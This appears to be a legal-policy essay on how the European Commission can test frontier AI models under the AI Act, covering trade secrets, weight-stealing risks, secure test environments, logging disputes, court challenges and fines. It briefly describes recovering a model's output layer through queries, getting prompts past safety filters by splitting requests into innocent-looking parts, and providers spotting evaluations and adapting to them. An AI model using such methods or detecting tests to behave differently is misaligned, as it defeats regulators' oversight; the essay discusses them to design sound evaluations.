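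Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids EU officials, even after they leave their jobs, to disclose professional secrets, particularly information about companies. It covers members of the institutions and committees, officials and other servants of the EU, which doesn't obviously include contractors. Article 3(3) of the European Commission's Implementing Regulation therefore extends the duty to appointed experts.

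The Commission can be liable for a leak. In *Adams* (1985), it had passed on documents that let the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche identify the employee who had informed on it. The Court of Justice ordered the Commission to compensate him for half his losses, because he was partly responsible for them. Compensation doesn't restore secrecy, and damages for a stolen frontier model could be enormous, so the Commission has its own reasons to avoid holding model weights.

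BSA's objection to handing over weights relied partly on the Trade Secrets Directive. This 2016 law protects information that is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and has been subject to reasonable steps by its holder to keep it secret. Weights clearly qualify. But the Directive doesn't override EU rules that require companies to disclose trade secrets to public authorities, so a provider can't rely on the Directive to refuse to comply with an access decision.

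Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, describe trade secrets as a "conditional constraint" and discuss *CK v Dun & Bradstreet*. In that case, an Austrian phone company refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held in 2025 that a company that invokes trade secrets against such a customer must show the information to an authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The case concerned data protection law, but the same reasoning fits model evaluations, where a company may have good grounds for hiding information from its rivals and the public but still have to show it to the regulator.

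The rules on experts' security are looser. CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to verify an expert's security before appointment and to require deletion of the data afterwards. Under the final Article 3(2), the Commission must "take into account and assess" whether the expert has, or has access to, security protocols. Article 3(4) also applies the duties of necessity, security and deletion in Article 78(2) to experts. Neither provision sets a minimum standard, so a laboratory with its own secure servers and a consultant with an encrypted laptop could both claim to have protocols. The Commission should set one in the expert's contract.

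Article 9 of the Implementing Regulation, on business secrets, covers information that the Commission obtains for formal proceedings. An evaluation can take place before those proceedings open, in which case only Article 78 and the Treaty protect the provider's secrets. Article 78(5) lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have signed a suitable confidentiality arrangement. A provider might reasonably ask at the start whether the Commission intends to do this.

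### How the provider's secrets could leak

In 2024, RAND listed 38 distinct ways to attack a company's model weights, a figure that BSA cited to the Commission. That list predates AI agents that can break into companies. Stanciuc describes incidents in which such agents got into Hugging Face, whose business is storing models, and three other firms. These incidents suggest that an attacker may no longer need a large team of skilled people to reach the places that hold weights.

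Insiders are a threat too. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems. He had legitimate access to the material, as an evaluator would. According to prosecutors, he pasted it into a notes application, turned it into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account.

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) rates threats to remote evaluations from 1 to 5 on two scales, the attacker's resources and how deliberate the leak is. State espionage scores 5 on both, and an access key accidentally posted online scores 1 on both. Many of the scenarios involve evaluators' mistakes, such as falling for a phishing email or storing passwords in an unsecured folder. A thief who got a key to a version of the model without safeguards could use it for cyberattacks until somebody revoked the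 key, even without copying the weights.

An evaluator can also infer some secrets from a model's outputs. In its last step, a language model multiplies an internal list of *h* numbers by a fixed table with *V* rows and *h* columns to get a score for each of the *V* tokens in its vocabulary. The scores can therefore vary in only *h* independent directions, whatever the prompt, and *h* is usually much smaller than *V*. An evaluator who collects more than *h* complete sets of scores can find *h*, a measure of the model's size, by counting these directions.

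Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used this idea in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). For less than $20, they recovered that entire last table, up to a mathematical transformation, for two small OpenAI models. The rest of the weights stayed secret. Bucknall and colleagues think contracts could deal with this risk, and software might be able to detect such attacks from their systematic queries. But the software would have to examine the testers' queries, which the regulator may want to prevent.

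The practical way to keep experts from carrying know-how from one company to another is to limit what they learn. Charnock and colleagues list measures that other industries already use, including accounts that expire automatically, reading rooms for sensitive documents and access only to what each person's role requires.

### Testing without taking the weights away

The alternatives to handing over a copy of the weights differ in what testers can do and in how much the provider can see.

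| Method | Tests it allows | Can the provider watch? | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended API | Prompts, fine-tuning and internal signals, if the provider has built the functions | Yes | Usable now |
| Provider's premises | Almost any, including new methods | Usually | Voluntary pilots |
| Secure room run by somebody else | Almost any that the room's hardware can support | Not if it has no control over the equipment | Routine for source code, unusual for large models |
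| Hardware enclave | Mainly benchmarks so far | In principle, no | Proofs of concept |
| Cryptographic proof | Narrow checks on a calculation | Usually | Research on smaller models |

With an extended API, testers send instructions to the provider's servers and receive results, such as the activations for a given prompt. A tool called NNsight already lets researchers read and change a model's internals remotely, and a US project, the National Deep Inference Fabric, runs such experiments on large open models. The provider has to build and maintain the API's functions, but the testers' costs are low.

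Bucknall and colleagues describe one proposal for a flexible API that would require the model's owner to read and approve every piece of the auditor's code. That might suit a friendly audit, but in an enforcement case it would give the provider advance notice of each test and a veto over it.

Testing on the provider's premises lets experts try methods that no API supports. In March 2025, *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* described this as the preferred option but unfeasible at the time, because governments might fear espionage and there was no international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy. OpenAI and Anthropic have since agreed to have evaluators inside their companies, so it is clearly possible when the company consents. Compelling a company is harder, because Article 92 gives officials no right to enter a building and the US government might object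 to EU officials investigating in California. A secure terminal in the provider's European office would probably avoid both problems.

Testers in a secure room use equipment that isn't connected to the internet, and they can't take copies away. American patent litigation has used such rooms for years. The model protective order of the federal court for Northern California requires source code to be kept on a secured computer without network access and bans copying it to storage devices. Many such protective orders let the code's owner watch reviewers for copying, but not read their notes.

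A room for a frontier model needs more equipment. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes about a terabyte of memory. A single server with eight high-end AI chips can hold that and costs several hundred thousand euros. The server would be too slow for some large test runs, and somebody would have to move the weights to the room and prove afterwards that no copy remained.

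Britain has tried something similar with telecoms equipment. From 2010, security-cleared staff examined the Chinese company Huawei's source code at a centre in Banbury that Huawei owned. In 2018 the centre's oversight board reported that it could give only limited assurance, partly because staff could not confirm that the code they reviewed matched the software running in British networks. A secure room for AI models would have the same weakness unless testers compared the model inside it with the one on sale.

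A hardware enclave is a protected part of a computer chip. An evaluation in one would go roughly like this:

1. The provider and the regulator agree on a testing program.
2. The chip loads the program and signs a fingerprint of it, and both sides check that the fingerprint matches.
3. The provider sends the weights in encrypted form, and the regulator sends its test questions in the same way.
4. The program decrypts both inside the enclave, where the computer's operator can't read them.
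5. The program runs the tests and releases only the results that the two sides agreed on.

Secure enclaves are the only method in the table designed to protect both sides' secrets by technical means. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* called them the most promising way to protect the inputs but said it was unknown whether they could handle models with billions of parameters. Jianwei Zhu and colleagues had already tested this in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024). They found that the protection slowed most typical queries by less than 7 per cent, and that the slowdown was close to zero for the largest model they tried, with 70 billion parameters. Frontier models run on many chips, so their operators also have to protect the traffic between chips.

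The testing software is less mature than the chips. Bucknall and colleagues note that a 2024 proof of concept by Andrew Trask and colleagues could run only benchmarks and revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator. According to Charnock and colleagues, it also required all parties to be online at the same time.

Trusting the hardware is a more serious problem. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that extracts secret keys from recent Intel and AMD enclaves with equipment costing less than $1,000. With those keys, an attacker can forge the signed fingerprint that the two sides rely on. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a provider has if the enclave is in its own data centre. An enclave there would protect the weights better than the tests, so the machine should be in a building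 that neither side controls.

Cryptography could in theory remove the need to trust any hardware. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer process data it can't read, but *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* judged it far from ready for modern language models. Zero-knowledge proofs are closer to practical use. They let a provider prove it did a calculation correctly without revealing the weights. In *zkLLM* (2024), Haochen Sun and colleagues produced such a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes.

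Suppose the officials testing the chatbot wanted a proof for each of their 4,000 attempts at network attacks. At 15 minutes each, the proofs would take about 42 days, even if one proof could cover a whole attempt, which is unlikely. Spot checks are more realistic. The provider could commit to one set of weights at the start and then prove that 50 answers the officials picked at random came from those weights. That would take up to 12.5 hours on the same assumptions, though a frontier model is far larger. Unlike a hash, the proofs would also show that the API was running those weights.

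In its first case, the Commission will probably have to use an extended API, plus a terminal on the provider's premises for anything the API doesn't support. These are the most practical options, but both let the provider watch the tests.

### Why the tests need protection

A provider that sees the test questions can train its next model on them, and a high score then shows only that the model has seen the answers. To avoid this risk, the creators of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles for AI, didn't use their fully private test set on OpenAI's o3 model. They used a "semi-private" set, according to Bucknall and colleagues, because they would have had to send the questions through the company's API. Some questions are also dangerous in themselves, since a good test of whether a model can help make a pathogen may contain information that the public shouldn't have.

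A company that knows a test's method can sometimes cheat on it without knowing the questions. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected an official emissions test from the steering wheel's position, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running, and then turned the emissions controls fully on. Bucknall and colleagues point out that an AI company wouldn't need such software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and still controls the model.

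Keeping tests secret from the provider has a drawback, because its staff often know best how to get good results out of their model. After an early audit by the organisation now called METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. In an enforcement case, officials can ask the provider for advice on settings and tools without showing it the test tasks.

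The Commission also can't keep every test secret forever. If it relies on a result to prove an infringement, the provider will be entitled to challenge the evidence, and the provider's lawyers and outside experts may need to see the tasks. The Commission should therefore split its tasks at random before testing, use one part in the case and keep the other secret for testing later models.

### The dispute over logs

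AI companies routinely record who uses their systems and what they send. In March 2026 the Commission proposed a power to make providers "disable and remove" any logging that could track its access to a model. Uuk welcomed the proposal in his feedback for the Future of Life Institute, because a provider could otherwise monitor the tests and adapt the model's behaviour to them.

Industry groups objected strongly. BSA said the power had no basis in Article 92 and would leave a provider unable to verify that officials had used its source code or weights only for the evaluation. CCIA Europe argued that switching off logs would conflict with the duty in Article 55(1)(d) to protect models with systemic risk against attack. It said this might also conflict with data protection, cybersecurity and financial rules that other authorities enforce.

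The Actuarial Association of Europe, which has no models of its own to protect, raised a third objection in its *Response to the European Commission Consultation on the Draft Implementing Regulation* (2026). Actuaries want regulators to examine these models properly because insurers and pension funds use them. The association pointed out that inspectors normally keep an audit trail as a safeguard. It warned that without records the Commission might struggle to prove what its testers did, which would make any later measure against the provider harder to justify.

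Article 2(3) of the final Implementing Regulation lets the Commission require a provider to disable logging "to the extent necessary to ensure the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation process". Both PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) and Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reported that the March draft already contained this limit, so it was not a concession to the critics. The Commission's main change was to delete the words "and remove". A provider may therefore have to switch off its logging temporarily, but it doesn't have to uninstall the software or, presumably, erase records it already has.

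BSA's legal argument is weaker than its practical one. Article 92(6) lets the Commission set detailed arrangements for evaluations, and protecting the tests seems to be a normal part of that. Article 78(1)(b) also lists the Act's effective implementation, including investigations and audits, among the things confidentiality should protect, and the European Commission's *Recital 167* mentions effective implementation alongside trade secrets. Neither text expressly requires a provider to stop logging, but together they make it hard to argue that confidentiality exists only for the provider's benefit.

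The conflict with Article 55 is probably manageable, since the Commission could hardly fine a provider for obeying the Commission's own order. But a data protection or financial authority might still penalise the provider for the missing logs. The Commission should therefore ask the provider which logs other laws require before ordering it to turn off any logging.

Although the actuaries' point is the strongest of the three, it is an argument for the Commission to keep good records of its own. A court will want to see the prompts, answers and settings behind each result, but that doesn't mean the provider has to hold them.

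Uuk's argument for the power also needs some qualification, because version checks would already make it risky for a provider to change the model during the evaluation. Switching off the logs adds some protection against this, but the bigger benefit is that the Commission can reuse the same tests afterwards.

The power's main weakness is that the Commission can't easily check whether the provider has obeyed. Some companies promise certain customers that they will keep no data, but Bucknall and colleagues say it is unclear whether an evaluator could verify such a promise. They knew of no work on a cryptographic guarantee that an API's operator isn't logging.

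The Commission could check later for signs that its tests had leaked. Suppose it used 200 tasks in the evaluation and kept 200 similar ones in reserve. If the provider's next model solves 70 per cent of the used tasks and 50 per cent of the reserved ones, the gap is about four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The leak could still have come from one of the Commission's experts, but officials would know that they needed new tests and had reason to investigate.

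### Records that both sides could accept

"Logging" covers several kinds of record, and the two sides disagree about only some of them.

| Record | Why the provider wants it | What it reveals about the tests | Possible solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who connected, and when | To detect stolen passwords | Very little | The provider keeps it |
| How much data left the system | To detect theft of the weights | Very little | The provider keeps it and sets a limit |
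| Prompts and answers | To check that testers kept to their purpose | Nearly everything | The Commission keeps it and the provider does not |
| Alerts from safety filters | To detect misuse | The subject and the successful attacks | The provider switches off recording for the test accounts |
| Commands on the provider's servers | To detect tampering or copying | Some of the methods | A third party keeps it |

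Limiting the amount of data that leaves the system is a particularly useful way to protect the model's weights, because it works however little the provider knows about the prompts. The full run of 4,000 attempts in the chatbot case uses about 2 billion tokens. At roughly four bytes each, that is 8 gigabytes of text, less than 1 per cent of the size of a trillion-parameter model. The provider could cap outgoing data at, say, 20 gigabytes, which would leave room for the test but be too little for anyone to smuggle out the weights through that channel.

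The cap would not work if testers needed to export activations. If one layer produces 10,000 numbers per token at two bytes each, 2 billion tokens produce 40 terabytes. Testers who need activations should therefore run their analysis on the provider's side and export only the conclusions.

For the remaining records, BSA proposed a jointly agreed logging protocol, and CCIA Europe suggested controlled environments where logging stays enabled. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral intermediary that sees the whole evaluation and tells each side what it needs to know. They expect companies to resist giving up control, and the intermediary would have to be trustworthy and unbiased. A national cybersecurity agency might have the skills, but a provider from outside the EU may not consider it neutral.

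An intermediary could hold the logs without being able to read them on its own. The system encrypts each record, and the provider, the Commission and the intermediary each get one of three keys, any two of which open the log. If the provider suspects that a tester copied source code, it has to convince either the Commission or the intermediary to help open the log. Each record can also include a hash of the previous one, so that a record changed later no longer matches the hash stored in the next. If the intermediary receives the latest hash every hour, neither the provider nor the Commission can change earlier records undetected.

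This arrangement would hold the Commission's testers to account, but it can't stop a dishonest provider from making a second, secret log on its own servers. Preventing that requires equipment outside the provider's control. The Commission will have to decide case by case whether its tests are valuable enough to justify the expense. Hundreds of new hacking tasks that took months to write might be, but a public benchmark clearly isn't.

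### Models on other companies' clouds

An order for a provider to disable its logs doesn't bind the cloud companies it rents computers from, which may keep their own logs. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out computers and also develop their own models, so a test of another company's model could leave traces on the servers of a rival that expects to face the same test.

BSA asked for a separate procedure for the Commission to deal directly with hosting companies, but the Implementing Regulation doesn't include one. The simplest solution is for the Commission to order access to a copy that the provider runs on dedicated machines, with encryption keys that the cloud company doesn't hold. Officials would still need to compare this copy with the version on each cloud platform, because platforms may add their own filters.

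CCIA Europe complained that providers had no chance to suggest safe ways of sending real-time data through an API. Under the final Article 14(4), the Commission "may invite" a provider to propose other methods before it decides. It would be sensible to invite proposals every time, since the provider knows which connections it can protect.

### Open-weight models

Most of these difficulties disappear when a provider has published a model's weights. The Commission can download them and run every test that requires them without asking anyone. The provider can't log the tests or secretly swap the model, and a leak of the weights would do no harm because they are already public.

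Thousands of companies may be running such a model, and BSA rightly says that the original provider may not host it at all. In that case, an order for access to "the infrastructure used for hosting" would make little sense. But the provider may also sell a hosted version with extra filters, and testing the downloaded file doesn't show how well those filters work. The training data, training code and internal test results may still be secret, and the Commission would need the provider's cooperation to see them.

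Independent researchers can repeat published tests, which makes the Commission's findings easier to check. But if the Commission published its tasks, anyone could train on them, including developers of models it has yet to test.

### What the public could learn

Neither Article 92 nor the Implementing Regulation requires the Commission to publish the results of an evaluation. Uuk criticised the draft for omitting this requirement, and the final text omits it too. He wanted the Commission to publish summaries detailed enough to tell the public what it had assessed and found. Without them, he argued, journalists, civil society and the European Parliament could not properly oversee how the Commission enforces the Act.

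EU competition law requires the Commission to publish the main content of its decisions to fine companies, leaving out business secrets. Article 101 of the AI Act requires it only to inform the AI Board about fines on model providers. However, Article 9(3) of the Implementing Regulation lets the Commission ask companies which parts of a decision they consider confidential, which suggests that it expects to publish some decisions. Under Article 78(4) of the AI Act, the confidentiality rules also don't affect the Commission's right to issue warnings, so it could alert the public to a dangerous model before a case ends.

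Members of the public can also request documents under the EU's general transparency law, but the law has exceptions for commercial interests and investigations. In *EnBW* (2014), the Court of Justice allowed the Commission to presume that releasing documents from a cartel file would harm those interests. The Commission would probably ask for the same presumption in AI cases.

Regulators have good reasons for some caution about publishing test results. A detailed account of a successful attack can help others repeat it until the provider fixes the problem. A premature summary can also be unfair to the provider. In *Pergan* (2007), the EU's General Court held that the Commission could not publish findings of guilt about a company that had no way to challenge them in court. A summary published before a final decision should therefore report what the testers measured and leave out any conclusion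 about a breach.

A useful summary could contain:

- the model's public name, a version number and the dates of the tests
- the risk that the testers investigated and the kind of access they had
- anything they asked for and didn't get
- the number of tasks and attempts, the main results and their margins of error
- the names of outside experts and any ties to AI companies
- the provider's reply, and any changes it has made since

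For the chatbot, the summary might report that testers got 120 of 300 new prompts past the filters within two weeks. It would leave out the prompts themselves and the method, which was to split a request into innocent-looking parts. If the provider then improved its filters and only nine of the 300 still got through, the summary should also give that figure and warn that attackers will try other prompts.

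The Commission could follow the practice in software security, where researchers often give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. A fixed period would stop a provider from delaying publication by leaving the repair unfinished. The Commission should also publish evaluations that found nothing wrong, with the same details about access and test size. Otherwise every announcement of an evaluation would look like an accusation, and a company that passed a short, shallow test could advertise the result as proof that its model had no problems.

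## The provider's rights, and penalties for refusal

Suppose the Commission notifies the chatbot's provider of its access decision on Monday 1 March 2027. The provider has ten working days, until 15 March, to open the API. It can comply, ask for more time, go to court or refuse.

More time is the easiest of these to get. Article 13(1) of the European Commission's Implementing Regulation requires the Commission to consider both the provider's right to be heard and the needs of the investigation when it sets a deadline. If a provider asks before 15 March for another week to set up dedicated machines, the Commission will probably agree, but it probably won't grant three months.

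### Going to court over access

The EU courts can review every decision the Commission takes under the Act, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*. The provider would sue in the General Court and could later appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. It has two months to sue, plus ten days the court's rules add for distance, which gives it until 11 May. But suing doesn't suspend the decision, and by 11 May a provider that had withheld access would be eight weeks late in giving it.

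AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, objected early on that the draft Implementing Regulation gave providers no way to contest the terms of access before complying. It cited Article 47 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which guarantees an effective remedy (PPC Land, 2026). The final text has no such mechanism either, but the EU treaties partly fill the gap by letting a provider ask the General Court's president to suspend the decision. The provider must show that it has an arguable case, that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm, and that its interest in suspension outweighs the public interest.

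Facebook sought a suspension in 2020, when the Commission demanded internal documents in a competition case and threatened a penalty of €8 million a day. The president of the General Court let Facebook hold back documents with sensitive personal data until both sides could go through them in a virtual data room. The court dismissed Facebook's main case almost three years later. An AI provider might get a similarly limited suspension. It would struggle to show irreparable harm from API access, which it can close when the tests end. But a leak of the model's weights can't be undone, so the president might suspend the demand for a copy of them and leave the rest of the order in force.

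For most providers, it makes more sense to comply and sue at the same time. In *Roquette Frères*, a competition case, the Court of Justice (2002) noted that if the EU courts annul an inspection decision, the Commission can't use the evidence it collected. The same rule would presumably apply to test results. The Commission could start again with a better decision, but by then the provider might have replaced the model.

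### A hearing before the order

Providers may also have a right to comment before the Commission orders access. Article 94 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, gives them the procedural rights in Article 18 of *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), the EU's general law on product checks. Article 18 requires an authority to state the exact grounds for any "measure, decision or order" and normally to give the company at least ten working days to comment first. If the matter is too urgent for that, the authority must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review what it did.

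On a plain reading, Article 18 covers decisions, including access decisions, so the provider gets ten days' notice. This argument is stronger than the one the Court rejected in *National Panasonic*, which relied on general principles. But the text on EUR-Lex (2024) also lets national authorities make unannounced inspections, which would be impossible if every investigative step required that notice. Article 18 may therefore apply only to corrective measures, such as an order to withdraw a product.

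The Commission could avoid the dispute by sending the provider a draft decision and waiting ten working days, since a two-week delay is much less harmful than losing the evidence. In the meantime, the Commission should tell the provider to preserve the current version of the model.

### Self-incrimination

A company might object that opening its model to investigators forces it to give evidence against itself. EU law on this comes mostly from *Orkem v Commission*, a 1989 judgment about a French chemicals company suspected of price-fixing. In that case and a parallel one brought by the Belgian company Solvay, decided the same day on the same grounds, the Court of Justice (1989) held that the Commission may compel a company to supply facts and existing documents, even if they prove an infringement. But the Commission can't compel answers that might amount to admitting one. For example, it could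 not make Orkem describe every "concerted measure" adopted to support price initiatives, because by answering, Orkem would have conceded that there were some.

In *Mannesmannröhren-Werke AG v Commission of the European Communities* (2001), the Court of First Instance (now the General Court) applied the same distinction to a German steel tube maker. The Commission had asked for the dates, participants' names, agendas and minutes of the company's meetings with competitors. Where the company couldn't find documents, it had to describe the purpose of the meetings and what was decided. The court held that this last request went too far. But it refused to recognise an absolute right to silence for companies, partly because they can still argue later that the facts mean something else.

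Running a model doesn't require its provider to make any statement. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Saunders* (1996) that the right not to incriminate oneself doesn't cover material that exists independently of the suspect's will, such as blood samples or documents seized under a warrant. A model on sale seems to fit that description easily. A version without refusals fits slightly less easily if the provider has to make it specially, but making it still isn't a confession.

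The defence is more useful against written questions sent alongside the tests:

| Demand | Can the Commission compel it? |
|---|---|
| Which effort settings did your testers use? | Yes, this is a fact |
| Send all internal messages about the choice of settings | Yes, even if they show negligence |
| Give us the API to the version on sale | Yes, the testers make their own observations |
| Why did you think this testing was enough under Article 55? | Doubtful, because it asks the provider to judge its own compliance |
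| Why did you fail to test properly? | No, any answer accepts that it failed |

The messages are likely to do the most damage. In the chatbot case, *Orkem* wouldn't protect the exchange about skipping the highest effort setting.

Legal privilege might protect some documents, but fewer than an American company would expect. In *AM&S* (1982), another competition case, the Court of Justice protected communications with independent lawyers entitled to practise in a member state. In *Akzo Nobel* (2010), it confirmed that this protection excludes in-house lawyers. The AI Act has no privilege rule of its own. If the courts applied these cases to it, the Commission could demand a Californian provider's emails with its own legal department about a model's risks.

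### Proportionality and reasons

Proportionality is a more promising defence. In *Hoechst v Commission* (1989), the Court of Justice held that public authorities need a legal basis to intervene in a company's private activities and may not do so arbitrarily or disproportionately. Under *Roquette Frères*, when the Commission wants help from the police for an inspection, a national judge checks that the force is not arbitrary or excessive. The judge can't demand the Commission's whole file or decide that the inspection was unnecessary. No national judge needs to approve access to a model, so the EU courts are the only judicial check on it.

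A provider would do best to challenge one item on the list rather than the whole evaluation. If it has offered a secure environment instead of a copy of the weights, and the decision doesn't explain why that is inadequate, the challenge could well succeed. Complaints about workload are weaker. In 2019 the General Court rejected the chip maker Qualcomm's objection that an information request was too burdensome to answer.

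A provider can also challenge the reasons given in the decision. In *HeidelbergCement* (2016), the Court of Justice annulled a demand for information because the Commission had described the suspected infringement too vaguely, even though its first inspections had taken place more than two years earlier. Neither the company nor the judges could tell from the decision whether the questions were necessary. An access decision that gave its purpose only as "to assess compliance with the AI Act" could be annulled for the same reason. A decision that identified the network attack risk, the provider's earlier reply and the gap in that reply should survive a challenge.

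### What a refusal costs

In the European Commission's text, Article 101(1) allows fines on four grounds: infringing the Act, failing to answer an information request properly, ignoring a measure requested under Article 93, and failing to provide access to a model. In each case the provider must have acted intentionally or negligently, and the maximum fine is 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum when turnover exceeds €500 million.

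| Worldwide turnover | 3 per cent | Ceiling | Ceiling as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €50 million | €1.5 million | €15 million | 30% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €2 billion | €60 million | €60 million | 3% |
| €30 billion | €900 million | €900 million | 3% |

These are maximums. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and whether the fine is proportionate. It must also take into account commitments that it has made binding and those in the Code of Practice. Article 101 contains no formula for calculating the fine, so a provider can't predict with much confidence how much it would be fined for refusing access.

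If an AI company belongs to a larger group, its maximum fine depends on whether the group's turnover counts or only its own. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked* reads Article 101 as referring to group turnover, as in competition law. If a subsidiary earns €1 billion and its group €300 billion, the ceiling is €9 billion on that reading and €30 million if only the subsidiary's turnover counts. Competition law reaches the group through the concept of an "undertaking", which can include several legal entities. Freshfields' reading is plausible, but a parent company would contest it because Article 101 refers only to "providers".

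A provider that expects an evaluation to expose a serious breach could be fined up to 3 per cent whether it cooperates or refuses, which weakens its incentive to cooperate. The Commission could try to fine it for both the breach and the refusal, but the Act doesn't make clear whether each infringement has its own ceiling. If one ceiling covers both, a provider with enough to hide might reasonably choose to refuse and accept the fine.

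Daily penalties would normally solve this problem, because the cost of refusing grows until the company complies. The Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act both allow up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a company with an annual turnover of €30 billion, that is about €4.1 million a day, which would reach €900 million after 219 days. Article 101 and the Implementing Regulation both mention "periodic penalty payments", but as Uuk pointed out, neither provides grounds, a procedure or a maximum for them. He asked the Commission to add these rules to the Implementing Regulation, but it did not.

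The Commission probably couldn't have imposed daily penalties. EU law requires a clear legal basis for a penalty, and a passing reference in a sentence about calculating fines hardly provides one. The Commission has overreached on daily penalties before. In its decision against Mannesmannröhren-Werke, it threatened a fine of 1,000 ecus a day, but at the hearing it conceded that it had neither the intention nor the power to enforce that part. In an AI case, it could issue a second access decision and fine the provider again for defying it, but each round would need new preliminary findings and more time for the provider to reply.

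The Commission can't simply send inspectors. Article 94 imports the procedural rights in the Market Surveillance Regulation but none of the powers in Article 14 of that regulation, which include entering any premises a company uses for business. Under *Hoechst*, an inspection needs a legal basis, so a provider could turn away an official who came to its office to examine a model, unless the visit fell under the separate rules for AI systems that the Digital Omnibus introduced.

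Even a power to inspect doesn't guarantee cooperation, though inspectors on site can at least see what a company is withholding. Sorainen (2026), a Baltic law firm, summarises a case against the shopping platform Temu under the EU's rules on foreign subsidies. The Commission inspected Temu in Ireland without warning in December 2025, and has taken the preliminary view that the company failed to hand over information about its management, IT systems and records.

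### Restricting or withdrawing a model

Losing the European market is the threat most likely to persuade a large provider to cooperate. Article 93(1)(c) of the AI Act lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model "where necessary and appropriate". Unlike the power to request mitigation in point (b), this power doesn't expressly depend on an earlier evaluation. The Commission could therefore argue that a provider which blocks an evaluation of a possibly dangerous model can't keep selling it. The Commission would still need some evidence of danger, because withdrawing a model merely to punish a refusal would probably be disproportionate.

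A provider that intentionally or negligently ignores a request can be fined. It should therefore be able to challenge the request in court, and Article 94 should normally give the provider ten working days to comment first.

Restricting a model is usually easier to defend than withdrawing it. The chatbot's provider could turn off the highest effort setting in the EU, limit the model's network tools to vetted customers or stop accepting new accounts. Withdrawal would also affect every business that has built a product on the model. For a model with published weights, withdrawal means little more than taking down the official download page. The Act defines recall for AI systems but not for models, so it is unclear what a recall would add.

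### Interim measures

For urgent cases, the Commission has a faster option in the interim measures under Article 5(3) of the Implementing Regulation, which it can order before opening proceedings. CCIA Europe argued in April that this power is unlawful:

1. An implementing act can't go beyond the law it implements.
2. The AI Act and the product-checking law provide for interim measures only against AI systems, not models.
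3. Article 5(3) creates that power for models.
4. It is therefore invalid, and the Commission should delete it.

It is settled law that only the legislature can grant powers that could seriously interfere with fundamental rights. In *Parliament v Council* (2012), a case about surveillance of the EU's sea borders, the Court of Justice annulled implementing rules partly because they gave border guards such powers. Keeping a company's main product off the market also seems like a serious interference. The legislature clearly knew how to write this power, since the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act both contain it.

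Uuk, who supported Article 5(3), replied that the provision only clarifies what the Commission may do. He called it indispensable to credible product safety law and consistent with the precautionary principle, because failures in a model can spread quickly to the products built on it. This is a good argument for the Commission having the power, but it gives less support to the Commission granting itself that power.

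*Camera Care* (1980) offers better support. The EU's competition regulation at the time didn't mention interim measures, yet the Court of Justice held that the Commission could order them because its final decisions might otherwise come too late to be effective. The measures had to be urgent, temporary and open to review by the Court. The Commission could argue that its power to have a model withdrawn under Article 93 similarly implies a power to act provisionally. On that reading, Article 5(3) would only set the conditions for using a power already in the Act.

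CCIA Europe's position is stronger, mainly because the legislature wrote the power into two similar laws shortly before it adopted the AI Act and left it out of this one. But the result may matter less than it seems, because the Commission could instead request a temporary restriction under Article 93(1)(c) and use the urgency exception in Article 94 to hear the provider afterwards. That request would have an undisputed legal basis and a clear sanction, since Article 101 allows a fine for ignoring a measure under Article 93 but doesn't mention interim orders.

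CCIA Europe asked, as a fallback, for proof of a "direct and immediate" risk and an express right to be heard. Article 5(3) contains neither, but an implementing act can't take away the hearing that Article 94 guarantees. Uuk wanted the Commission to keep the power to order interim measures after opening proceedings. The final text doesn't allow that, so the Commission would have to order them before it opens a case. The deadline for suing directly against the Implementing Regulation passed in October 2026, so a provider would now have to wait for an interim order and argue in its defence that Article 5(3) is invalid.

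### From opening a case to the written reply

The Commission can request information, evaluate a model and request measures before it opens formal proceedings. Opening proceedings mainly signals that a fine is possible. The Commission has no deadline for finishing the proceedings, but if it finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the case by a formal decision.

The Commission has to send preliminary findings before it can impose a fine. Article 7 of the Implementing Regulation gives the provider at least 21 days to reply, so if the chatbot's provider received the findings on Monday 4 October 2027, it would have until at least 25 October. The March draft set a minimum of 14 days, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). CCIA Europe wanted four weeks, or up to two months in complex cases.

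The reply may run to 50 pages of up to 4,700 characters each, or roughly 39,000 words, excluding annexes of evidence. That is enough for most arguments, though perhaps not for a dispute over both the law and hundreds of test tasks. CCIA Europe asked for a way to waive the limit, but the final text has none. The Commission may ignore anything that arrives late.

Competition procedure is more generous to the company in most respects, but it also gives the Commission stronger tools:

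| | AI Act | EU competition law |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum time to reply | 21 days | Four weeks |
| Length of the reply | 50 pages plus evidence | No fixed limit |
| Oral hearing | No right to one | On request |
| Independent hearing officer | No | Yes |
| Highest fine for obstruction | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 1% of turnover |
| Highest fine for the main infringement | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 10% of turnover |
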